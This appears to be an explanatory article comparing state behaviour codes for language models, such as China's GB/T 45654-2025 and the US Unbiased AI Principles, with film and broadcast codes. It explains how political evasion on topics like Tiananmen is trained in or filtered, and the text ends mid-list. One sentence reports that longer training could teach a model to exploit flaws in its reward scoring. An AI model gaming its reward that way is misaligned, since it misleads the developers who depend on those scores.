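# Government-specified behaviour codes for language models and how they get trained in

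## How a language model's behaviour is set, and which codes are compared

A behaviour code is a written set of rules for what a film, a broadcast or a language model must, may or may not say or show. American film studios and broadcasters worked under such codes for much of the twentieth century. Governments now write them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. China makes compliance a condition of offering a model to the public. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), its 2023 rules oblige providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The United States has no such general rule, but since July 2025 it has set conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, also proposed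 treating some undisclosed political steering of a model as deceiving customers.

A language model generates each answer only when someone asks for it, so a censor can't review its answers beforehand the way a film censor reviews a script or a reel. A rule about the answers has to act on the several layers that produce them, which a developer builds at different times and by different methods.

The question of what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 can be used to follow them. In June of that year, Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, and the Chinese government has suppressed discussion of it ever since. Researchers who test Chinese models often ask about it.

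### Training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. To write an answer, the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pretraining, the first stage, gives those numbers their values. The developer runs the model through a vast collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting the parameters at each point to make the actual next word a little more probable. Nobody writes an answer about 1989 at this stage. What the model can produce on the subject depends on the collection, so a developer who wanted a different answer would have to change the text in it.

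China's national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, requires providers to screen their training data. The English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a provider must sample it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must also filter all the remaining data. It is hard to guess how well this keeps a model from learning about a famous event, since thousands of documents may describe the event and many can be removed without removing them all. Material added to the training data may matter as much as material removed. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that content from state-controlled media outlets appears in training collections, and that exposure to it can shift a model's output in favour of the leaders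 and institutions the outlets promote.

After pretraining alone, a model may continue the Tiananmen question with an encyclopaedia entry or more exam questions instead of answering it. The later stages of training, together called post-training, make it answer reliably.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write example answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them word by word. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how the Chinese model of that name was made, reports a first round with thousands of examples and another round later. An example answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests might be a refusal, an omission that describes the square and the student gatherings but leaves out the shooting, or a reframing that discusses the events at length in the government's own terms, as the restoration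 of order after a disturbance. The trained model will then tend to answer similar questions in the same way, including ones for which nobody wrote an example. GB/T 45654-2025 lists fine-tuning on safety-labelled data among the techniques a provider may use, and it requires a reviewer to approve every item.

Preference training relies on comparing answers, which is quicker than writing good ones. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Some developers train the model directly on these choices. Others first train a reward model, a second network that scores answers in line with the judge's choices. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. The judge was an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, which rated each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek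 kept only pairs whose two answers had clearly different scores.

This layer can give a model a position on Tiananmen that no one has written down. The judges only have to prefer the cautious answer, whether because of instructions, conviction or nervousness. A judge that is itself a model also passes on the effects of its own post-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates a batch of answers to one question, a program scores them, and the training step makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics, the program can check each answer against the correct result. An answer about Tiananmen cannot be checked this way, so a reward model scores it instead. DeepSeek trained a reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under what the company calls "predefined safety guidelines". The people who write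 such guidelines decide whether a frank account of 1989 is labelled safe.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow through. R1's method, group relative policy optimisation, draws a group of answers to each question (16 in the settings DeepSeek reports) and gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 12 of the 16 answers about Tiananmen are evasive and score 1, while four are frank and score 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each evasive answer then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each frank one −1.73, so the next adjustment of the parameters makes evasive answers more likely and frank ones less likely. A further term in the formula keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, so that no single batch changes it much. Over many such questions, frank answers become rare.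 If all 16 answers already score the same, the numerator is zero and the scores have no effect on the parameters. This stage would therefore not change an evasive habit that fine-tuning had already made universal, unless someone scored it differently.

In the training described in *DeepSeek-R1*, each general question belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scored it. If a developer put the Tiananmen question in the safety set, the model would earn no reward for being informative about it. This example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how DeepSeek treated political questions, since the safety categories it published concern discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. DeepSeek used the general rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training on them could teach the model to exploit flaws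 in the scoring.

### The software around the model

Once training ends the parameters stay fixed until the developer trains again. Two layers remain, and both belong to whoever runs the service.

The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the operator places before every conversation, usually where users can't see them. A one-sentence instruction to avoid Chinese political history could make the model refuse a question about Tiananmen that it would otherwise answer in full. The operator can add that sentence and remove it the same day, without retraining the model.

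An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces its text before or after the user sees it. DeepSeek has described the filter on its own service. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a page of safety standards, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. One of the standards requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which is broad enough to cover almost any political rule. The filter can remove a complete account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown even after the user has started reading it.

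Filters like this can substantially change how a service responds. On DeepSeek's 1,120 in-house safety questions, R1 alone refused 5.6 percent. With the filter running, refusals rose to 27.3 percent, and the share of answers that the company's test counted as unsafe fell from 25.2 to 8.5 percent. Those questions covered the four safety categories above, so the figures measure the filter's effect in those categories but don't show how it handles political questions.

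In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts from 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They put each claim in four ways, which made 200 prompts. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the model Kimi K3, blocked 55 of them at its API, the interface through which other software calls a model, and returned an error code instead of an answer. *InfoOps Bench* scores these blocks as refusals but attributes them to the provider rather than the model. The researchers could tell the difference because of the error code, which outsiders don't have for most systems.

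A model's refusal rate can also depend on how testers access the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) encountered this problem while testing something else. Across 23,736 attempts at financial questions, models from Chinese providers refused 18 times, mainly when the accompanying documents named Chinese political leaders. Kimi K2.6 never refused, but the testers had used a proxy service, which the paper warns can hide a filter that the vendor's own connection would have applied.

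A provider can hardly comply with GB/T 45654-2025 by relying on a filter without also shaping the model itself. The standard requires keyword or similar checks on what users type, but it also requires at least 90 percent of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed risks. It defines that output as text straight from the model, before any other processing.

The American purchasing rules let agencies ask vendors about the same layers. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, an agency that wants more than the minimum paperwork may request details of pretraining, post-training, system prompts and content filters. It may also ask about any changes a vendor made to satisfy another government's regulations.

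### Open weights

With most commercial models, a user who gets an evasive answer about Tiananmen cannot tell whether it came from the model's training or from the software around the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, and run them without the developer's service or filters. An auditor (an outsider who systematically tests a released model) can load these weights on a private machine, leave the system prompt blank and ask the question again. If the model now answers fully, the surrounding software caused the evasion; otherwise, the cause was training.

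Liu and colleagues write that a restriction in the serving software applies only to the provider's own service, while one trained into the weights is in every copy of the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues that compared DeepSeek's online service with local copies. R1's censorship-like behaviour persisted across languages. It also passed into smaller models distilled from R1, meaning they learned from its outputs, and a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain that transfer.

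Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study its internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds one "feature" (a recurring pattern of activity inside a model) in R1 and another in Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. It then measures how much the feature changes answers to 30 neutrally phrased questions on topics including Tiananmen.

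R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many testers rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading the model, and the access route may again affect their results. Evasion in the weights could also come from either pretraining or post-training, and testing only the finished model can't show which. Testers can better distinguish the two if the developer also publishes the pretrained model, as DeepSeek did for R1.

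A developer's motive is even harder to establish. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) use the word "censorship" only for restrictions that companies apply because a government compels them, not for biases that models inherit from their data or from human raters. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) observe that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation all at once, and that outsiders struggle to separate these effects.

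### The codes

The older codes come from American film and broadcasting. Hollywood studios adopted their own content code, the Production Code, in 1930, enforced it from 1934 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade association, wrote similar codes for radio and television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, enforced the Fairness Doctrine until 1987 and still restricts indecency.

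China's Interim Measures of 2023 set the general rules for public generative AI services, and GB/T 45654-2025 supplies the technical detail. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it is enforced largely through registration, which a Chinese provider must complete with the authorities before offering such a service to the public. In the United States, Executive Order 14319 set out two Unbiased AI Principles for federal purchases, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The contract requirements don't apply to models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence, but the Office of Management and Budget still tells agencies to check these models before use.

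The newest text is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 7 July 2026. The FTC's theory, according to its announcement, is that companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers. The law firm Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the document is guidance rather than a rule.

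| Code | Year | Author | Medium | What it governed | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code | 1930 | Hollywood studios' trade association | Film | Moral content of films | From 1934, a fine and no showing in the major studios' cinemas |
| NAB codes | 1929 (radio), 1952 (television) | NAB | Radio and television | Programme content and advertising | Loss of the association's seal |
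| Fairness Doctrine | 1949 | FCC | Radio and television | Coverage of controversial public issues, with contrasting views | An order to provide airtime; at worst, the licence |
| Indecency rules | 1927 (statute), 1975 (FCC definition) | Congress and the FCC | Radio and television | Sexual and excretory language and images | Fines; at worst, the licence |
| Interim Measures | 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies | Generative AI | Services open to the public in mainland China | A warning, an order to correct, or suspension of the service |
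| GB/T 45654-2025 | 2025 | China's market regulator and standards administration | Generative AI | Training data, model output and service safeguards | Difficulty with registration |
| Unbiased AI Principles | 2025 | The US President, with guidance from OMB | Language models | Models that federal agencies buy | Termination of the contract |
| FTC proposal | 2026 | FTC | AI systems on sale to consumers | Undisclosed ideological steering of outputs | Nothing as a proposal; the theory points to a deception case |

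## When a behaviour code counts as the government's

Whether a behaviour code counts as the government's can be judged by who decides what a chatbot's answers may contain and what consequences a company faces for ignoring that decision. Counting any official influence would be too broad, because every developer has to obey laws and no commercial chatbot's rules would then count as private.

A behaviour code is government-specified when a public authority decides at least part of what a model must, may or may not say, and can penalise a company that ignores it. The penalty may be a refused licence, a lost contract, a fine or a credible threat. Officials who publish advice on political balance and do nothing to companies that ignore it have only recommended a code. If a consumer agency fines a company for breaking the company's own published promises, the state is enforcing a code that the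 company wrote.

A code can meet this definition without being bad. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors extended an investigation of the social network X to cover denialist posts by its chatbot, Grok. The French limit is as much the government's as the Chinese limit on discussing Tiananmen. Anyone who defends one and condemns the other needs other reasons, such as what the rule protects or whether an independent court could strike it down.

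### Four routes

A government can require companies to follow its rules before it approves a model for public release. China does this through registration. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which classifies the ways states influence the industry, describes Chinese licensing as an additional way of ensuring compliance with censorship. Because the authorities can keep the whole service off the market without showing that any particular answer did harm, companies have a strong reason to be cautious before release.

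A condition of purchase applies only to what the government buys. US agencies must write the Unbiased AI Principles into new contracts for language models, and can terminate a contract if the vendor breaches them and refuses to correct the problem. A vendor that dislikes these terms can still sell to other customers. The OMB memorandum does not govern how agencies regulate other people's use of AI, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

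Governments can also apply general law to a model's outputs without passing AI legislation. Drawing on a study of 12 countries and regions, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) reports in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that governments often use existing rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda. In July 2025, for example, a Turkish court ordered a block on posts in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan; insulting the president had long been a crime in Turkey. The FTC's 2026 proposal would use consumer law in a similar way. Developers then have to work out for themselves how older laws apply to language models.

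Some general laws target users instead. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, mention that Mexican authorities arrested two online journalists under a law on AI-generated images and voices, despite its exception for journalism. Such a law restricts what people do with a model's output and sets no rule for the model, although a nervous provider may block the same material.

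The fourth route is informal pressure, such as a letter, meeting or public complaint from an official who could make trouble for the company. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to several AI companies because their chatbots had placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and cited the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives. He filed no lawsuit. FIRE believes the threat "no doubt" created considerable pressure to revise outputs. That is plausible, but FIRE inferred it from the threat, not from an observed change in a chatbot.

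The Global Network Initiative divides the field differently, into binding rules, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Its binding rules include both licensing and general law, which should be separated because a licensing authority can act before the public sees any of the model's answers, while a prosecutor can usually act only after the model has given an objectionable one. Investment gives a government influence over the model's answers only when the money comes with conditions on content, as it does in Russia.

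A company's own policy can produce the same refusal as any of these routes. If a developer trains its model not to rank politicians because rankings bring complaints, the policy is private even if it pleases the government. One test of whether a policy is private is whether the company could drop it and risk only annoying its customers.

A government that speaks through its own chatbot, as the United States does on America.gov, is choosing its own words, and American law generally lets a government favour its own views when it speaks for itself. Government speech overlaps with procurement when an agency builds its chatbot on a purchased model, because the vendor's choices then become part of what the agency tells the public. OMB's memorandum allows for this by letting agencies decide that public-facing models need more documentation from the vendor.

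### Private rules adopted under threat

In 1913 Ohio created a board of censors and barred anyone from showing a film in the state without its approval, which it was to give only to films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". A distributor challenged the law as a restraint on free speech, but the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state in *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The justices reasoned that showing films was "a business, pure and simple", and so did not share the protection of the press. Several other states and many cities also had boards, which could cut or ban films with little constitutional risk until the Court reversed itself in 1952.

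Ohio's standard was clearly a government code. The Hollywood studios' Production Code is harder to classify. The studios adopted it partly to discourage the creation of more censorship boards, and their earlier list of subjects to avoid, from 1927, drew on what the existing boards kept cutting, so officials' tastes influenced the industry's rules. But no official had to approve the Code, and a studio that ignored it broke no law, though the trade association could fine it. Pressure also came from outside government. Catholic organisers threatened a boycott in 1934, the year that serious enforcement began.

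The Production Code is best described as a private code that a government threat helped to produce. The threat was a general one, that states might censor films whatever the studios did about a particular scene. Companies in many industries adopt rules to try to avoid regulation, and counting all of those as government codes would make the category too broad to be useful.

American courts now face a question about chatbots similar to the one in *Mutual Film*. FIRE cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the maker of a companion chatbot, as one case in which judges must consider whether a model's output is speech. If courts decide that it is merely a product, a state could try to license chatbots much as Ohio licensed films.

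The "family viewing hour" of 1975 came closer to being the government's own rule. Congress had pressed the FCC to act on sex and violence on television. The commission's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and urged them to keep the early evening suitable for children. The NAB then added a rule to its television code that entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience should not appear in the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it. This was formally self-regulation, but the Writers Guild and several producers sued, and the evidence included testimony and internal documents about what Wiley and the networks had discussed.

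In *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson found that Wiley had threatened the industry with regulatory action if it did not adopt the essence of his proposal. He held that the threat violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Broadcasters could still keep the family hour if they chose it independently, so the same schedule could be lawful or unlawful depending on why a network had adopted it.

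An appeals court vacated the ruling in 1979, on the ground that the FCC should have considered the complaint first, and in 1983 the FCC concluded that its chairman had not coerced anyone. The case is therefore a weak legal precedent. It is still an unusually good record of how an official can obtain a rule without issuing one, because the plaintiffs could examine more than the industry's own account. Unlike the states that worried Hollywood, Wiley had asked for something specific and had power over the networks' stations, which held FCC licences.

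India's government moved quickly between these forms in early 2024. In February, Google's chatbot Gemini, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, said that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. In an advisory on 1 March, the technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to make sure their models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

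The ministry issued the permission requirement as advice, though it looked like a condition of release, and no statute had created a procedure for granting permission. Companies still had reason to take it seriously, since the ministry warned in the advisory of penalties for breaking the existing rules on online platforms. After criticism from the industry, the ministry replaced the text on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement but keeping the instructions on bias and elections.

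Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure changed Gemini. Google began restricting answers about India's election that same month, but it had announced in December 2023, before the dispute about Modi, that it planned to limit election questions. India has since turned to binding rules. Hendrix and Jahangir report that it now requires prominent labels on AI-generated content and gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove material that the authorities flag. Those rules mainly concern what platforms carry, but an official again decides which content must be removed.

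### Russia and Vietnam

Russia's first law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, explain that it creates two special categories for general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. A Russian developer must have produced every component of a "sovereign" model, while a "national" model may contain foreign components available under an open licence. Both must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. They must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

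BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the values check is voluntary and that a favourable finding from a testing laboratory makes a developer eligible for state aid and public procurement. The law doesn't prohibit other models. An earlier draft was broader. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the government cut it from 21 articles to 13 after businesses complained about costs. Experts also warned that a ban on foreign models would have shut down working Russian services, many of which run on open models such as DeepSeek.

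The Russian scheme is closer in form to the American purchasing rule than to Chinese registration. The Russian and American governments both attach content conditions to benefits they control and leave other models on the market. The resemblance is limited, though. From March 2027 the Russian government may specify uses for which only sovereign or national models are allowed, and the list could extend beyond state information systems. Some systems already in operation have until September 2032 to comply. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, add that the four companies leading Russian development (Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS) all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. That dependence makes it hard for them to refuse a voluntary check.

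It is too early to say what answers a model must give to pass. Officials were still drafting the by-laws on cultural and spiritual values in October, according to *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a report in the government's official newspaper, Российская газета. Under the rule on foreign components, a "national" model built on open Chinese weights could inherit habits that the original developer trained in to satisfy the Chinese government, and the Russian laboratory might not notice them.

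Vietnam combines release conditions with general law. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), in force since March 2026, requires providers to classify their systems by risk and to notify the science ministry before launching medium- or high-risk ones. High-risk systems also need an assessment before use. These pre-release steps resemble Chinese registration, but the law's duties for high-risk providers concern matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human supervision, and don't prescribe a political position.

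The limits on content appear elsewhere in the Vietnamese law. Article 4 makes compliance with "Vietnamese cultural values" a general principle. Article 7 prohibits using AI for anything that other laws forbid, or for fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. Vietnam's existing bans on what people may publish therefore also cover AI. For example, the limits on what a chatbot may say about the ruling party are mainly in the criminal code rather than in the AI law's technical requirements.

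### May a government require neutrality in what it buys?

The American government's case for the Unbiased AI Principles rests largely on its position as a customer. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A government may choose what it buys.
2. An agency that pays for access to a language model is buying a product.
3. Political neutrality is a quality of that product, which a buyer may specify.
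4. So a government may require neutrality in the models it buys.

There are good arguments for the rule. Civil servants will use these models to summarise evidence and draft letters, and citizens who deal with an agency's chatbot can't switch to another agency. If the government specified nothing, it would still get a model that reflects some developer's political choices, which voters would have had no say in. Companies that object don't have to sell to the government. Under the wording that OMB quotes, the rule also lets a vendor build ideological judgements into its model's outputs if the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

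The first step holds for products, but the law limits it when the seller's own opinions are involved. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish collector claimed that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against such retaliation. An agency may reject a model for giving slanted answers to its staff, but it has a much weaker legal case for rejecting one because the company's chief executive criticised the president.

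Whether the third step holds depends on how the model is used. Neutrality matters a great deal in a chatbot that answers the public's questions on immigration, but hardly at all in some other products. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which it considers truth-seeking the more relevant principle. The argument also depends on an unsupported assumption that someone can define or measure neutrality well enough to put it in a contract.

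The second step is the most open to criticism. When an agency buys a desk, nobody else's desk changes, but a developer usually sells many customers access to the same model. If it retrains that model to satisfy an agency, schools, newspapers and private users get the altered version too. The spillover objection is that the government would then have changed what the public reads without passing a law about it.

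How easily a vendor can confine a government's code to government use depends on which layer the vendor changes. A system prompt or an output filter can apply to a single customer, and OMB's memorandum lists customer-specific instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. Changes made in post-training are harder to confine. A vendor could fine-tune a separate version for the government, but using one set of weights for everyone is cheaper because the vendor doesn't have to test, maintain and update both versions.

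Some evidence suggests that companies prefer uniform rules. Calvet-Bademunt notes that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so foreign governments may shape the answers American voters receive. This makes spillover from a federal contract likely enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show that any has occurred. Showing this would require comparing a vendor's public model before and after the vendor accepted the contract terms, and ruling out the effects of other changes made in the same update.

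The size of a contract is a poor guide to the government's influence. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1 an agency. The companies presumably hoped for larger contracts later and good relations with a government that also regulates them. A vendor with those hopes may adjust its public model to suit the government even if no contract clause requires it.

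Under American law, the government may define a programme it pays for but may not use the money to regulate speech outside it, a distinction that fits this dispute fairly well. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar family-planning projects from using its grants to counsel patients about abortion, because the clinics could still give that counselling outside the funded project. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule regulated speech outside the funded programme.

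Requiring the assistant on an agency's computers to stay neutral looks like part of the programme, while requiring the same of the vendor's public chatbot looks like an attempt to reach beyond it. OMB's memorandum is closer to the first case because it concerns the models that agencies procure. But if a vendor could meet the terms only by changing its model for everyone, it could argue that the condition reaches beyond the programme, however it is worded.

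That argument would face difficulties. The 2013 case concerned a pledge of belief. The Court rejected the suggestion that a group could sign the pledge and express the opposite view through an affiliate, because the group would look hypocritical. A company that sells a neutral model to an agency and a more opinionated one to the public has made no such pledge. A court might also treat neutrality as an ordinary product specification. The objection would then be that the specification is expensive to meet, which does not usually make a customer's specification unconstitutional.

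The law on coercion covers threats that go beyond the terms of a contract. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she offered in one meeting to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress someone's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

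Bailey's letter has several of these features, because he could enforce Missouri's consumer law and he objected to a particular political judgement. But attorneys general are entitled to investigate deception, and companies receive many letters that lead nowhere. A favourable ruling may also achieve little. When *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges granted Vullo immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts protected expression at risk. The Supreme Court has stated a limit on threats, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply quietly rather than test that limit.

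### How much officials and companies disclose

If a company complies quietly, outsiders can find little evidence of it. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content moderation, tried asking governments directly. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), a member's account of the project, describes freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether each agency had sought users' prompts or models' responses, or had asked for a model to produce or withhold specific information or to promote or avoid particular opinions.

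None of the 16 supplied the information. Twelve replied that they did not have it or had no relevant policy. South Africa's communications department gave no formal response. Britain's technology department said that answering would cost too much, and did not reply after the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal.

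These replies neither show secret pressure nor rule it out. An agency that has never contacted an AI company would truthfully answer that it has no information, but so might an agency whose minister telephoned a chief executive, if nobody kept a record of the call. An agency may also answer "no" after publicly trying to influence what models say. India's technology ministry was among the 12, although in March 2024 it had told platforms to keep their AI models from showing bias or threatening elections. The ministry may have read the request narrowly, or may not have counted a general advisory as contact with a model company.

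Companies disclose more about requests for users' data than about requests to change answers. Asare-Kyei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for prompts and responses, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content, and says it may tell users about such a request unless the law forbids it. The public has almost no information about what governments asked for.

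Secrecy also makes the coercion rule difficult to use. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not traced particular restrictions to particular officials. A chatbot's user would find that even harder, because the author of a deleted post can point to the post, while a model that learned in training to avoid a subject may never have produced the missing answer. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found leading models less likely to criticise governments that restrict expression, but could not establish whether anyone had intended this.

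Federal purchasing could reveal some of this information, since agencies may ask vendors what they changed to satisfy other governments. The question does not cover changes that American officials requested, and OMB's memorandum does not require agencies to publish the answers.

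## Who writes the rules, and what the rules say

Informal pressure leaves little public record, but the formal codes are public, and their clauses come in three kinds. A forbidden item is a subject or statement that must not appear, such as profanity or incitement to separatism. A general principle sets an aim, such as protecting the audience's morals, and someone has to decide which cases it covers. A positive duty requires a company to do something, such as present both sides of a controversy.

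The difference matters more for a language model than for a film, because a chatbot can comply with almost any ban by refusing to answer, but not with a duty to answer. The three kinds of rule also require different work from the developer. The developer can turn a list of forbidden items into keywords for an output filter, but has to write a principle into the guidelines for whoever judges the model's answers. For a positive duty, the developer usually needs examples of acceptable answers.

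### Film

In 1927 a committee of studio executives under Irving Thalberg of MGM wrote the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" for Hollywood's trade association. The list banned eleven subjects regardless of how a film treated them. These included profanity, drug trafficking, sexual relationships between black and white people, ridicule of the clergy and wilful offence to any nation, race or creed. Another 25 subjects needed special care, including the flag, sedition, sympathy for criminals and "excessive or lustful kissing".

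A producer could check a script against the eleven bans in an afternoon. The other 25 items gave him little guidance on, for example, how much safe-cracking he could show. A film could also avoid every listed subject and still make crime look attractive.

The Production Code of 1930 was an attempt to supply the missing theory. Two men from outside the studios drafted it. Martin Quigley was a Catholic who published a film trade paper, and Daniel Lord was a Jesuit priest and magazine editor from St Louis. Lord later recalled seeing a chance to connect the Ten Commandments with the most popular entertainment of the day. Thalberg and other producers offered their own draft, arguing that films reflect the morals audiences already hold. Will Hays, the association's president, preferred Lord's approach, and the studios adopted a code based on it in March 1930.

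The code opened with three general principles. A film must not lower its viewers' moral standards, so it must never direct their sympathy towards "crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin". It must present "correct standards of life", subject only to the needs of drama and entertainment. And it must not ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it. Twelve headings of "particular applications" followed, many of them carried over from 1927. Adultery could drive a plot if the film did not justify it or make it attractive. Clergymen could not be comic characters or villains. One application imposed a positive duty to represent the history and citizens of other nations fairly.

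Lord also wrote out his reasons, whereas the 1927 list had given none. He thought films could not have the latitude of books because they are more vivid and reach children and adults, the educated and the uneducated, all at once. He distinguished pity for a murderer from approval of murder. Some of his reasons were political, such as that a film could show one unjust judge but should not damage the audience's faith in the country's courts. Written reasons help an examiner decide cases that nobody listed, and they give a producer a basis for argument.

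The producers said in the preamble that they aimed to live up to the public's trust and that film could bring about "spiritual or moral progress". In return, they asked the public and its leaders for the freedom to keep improving their films. This request was the closest they came to mentioning the censorship boards they hoped to discourage.

### Radio and television

Broadcasters wrote their own codes through the NAB. In the first, in 1929, they promised not to air anything listeners would commonly regard as offensive and not to run commercials between 7 and 11 p.m.

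Under the 1939 revision, stations were not to sell time for the discussion of controversial issues, except in election broadcasts. They were to provide the time free and divide it fairly. The rule applied to all opinions, but it was a serious problem for Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who bought airtime for broadcasts that had become openly antisemitic. Many stations stopped carrying him, and he was off the air by the end of 1940. A neutrally worded rule can therefore mainly affect one speaker, and its drafters may know that when they write it.

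A committee of station and network executives drafted the television code in 1951, while Senator William Benton was proposing a citizens' board to review programmes and report to Congress. The drafters borrowed from both radio and the Production Code. They banned profanity and obscenity, even where only part of the audience would understand it, and barred programmes from presenting illicit sex as commendable. Their stated reason was that television enters the home, where the broadcaster should behave as a guest.

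The television code contained more positive duties than the film code. Broadcasters were to seek out programmes on important public controversies, represent the opposing sides fairly, and learn what their communities needed in education and culture. The duty to cover controversies fairly added little to their obligations, since the FCC already expected much the same under the Fairness Doctrine.

### China's 31 risks

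The most detailed list of forbidden content for language models is Appendix A of GB/T 45654-2025, which sets out 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", has eight items in CSET's translation:

- inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
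- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
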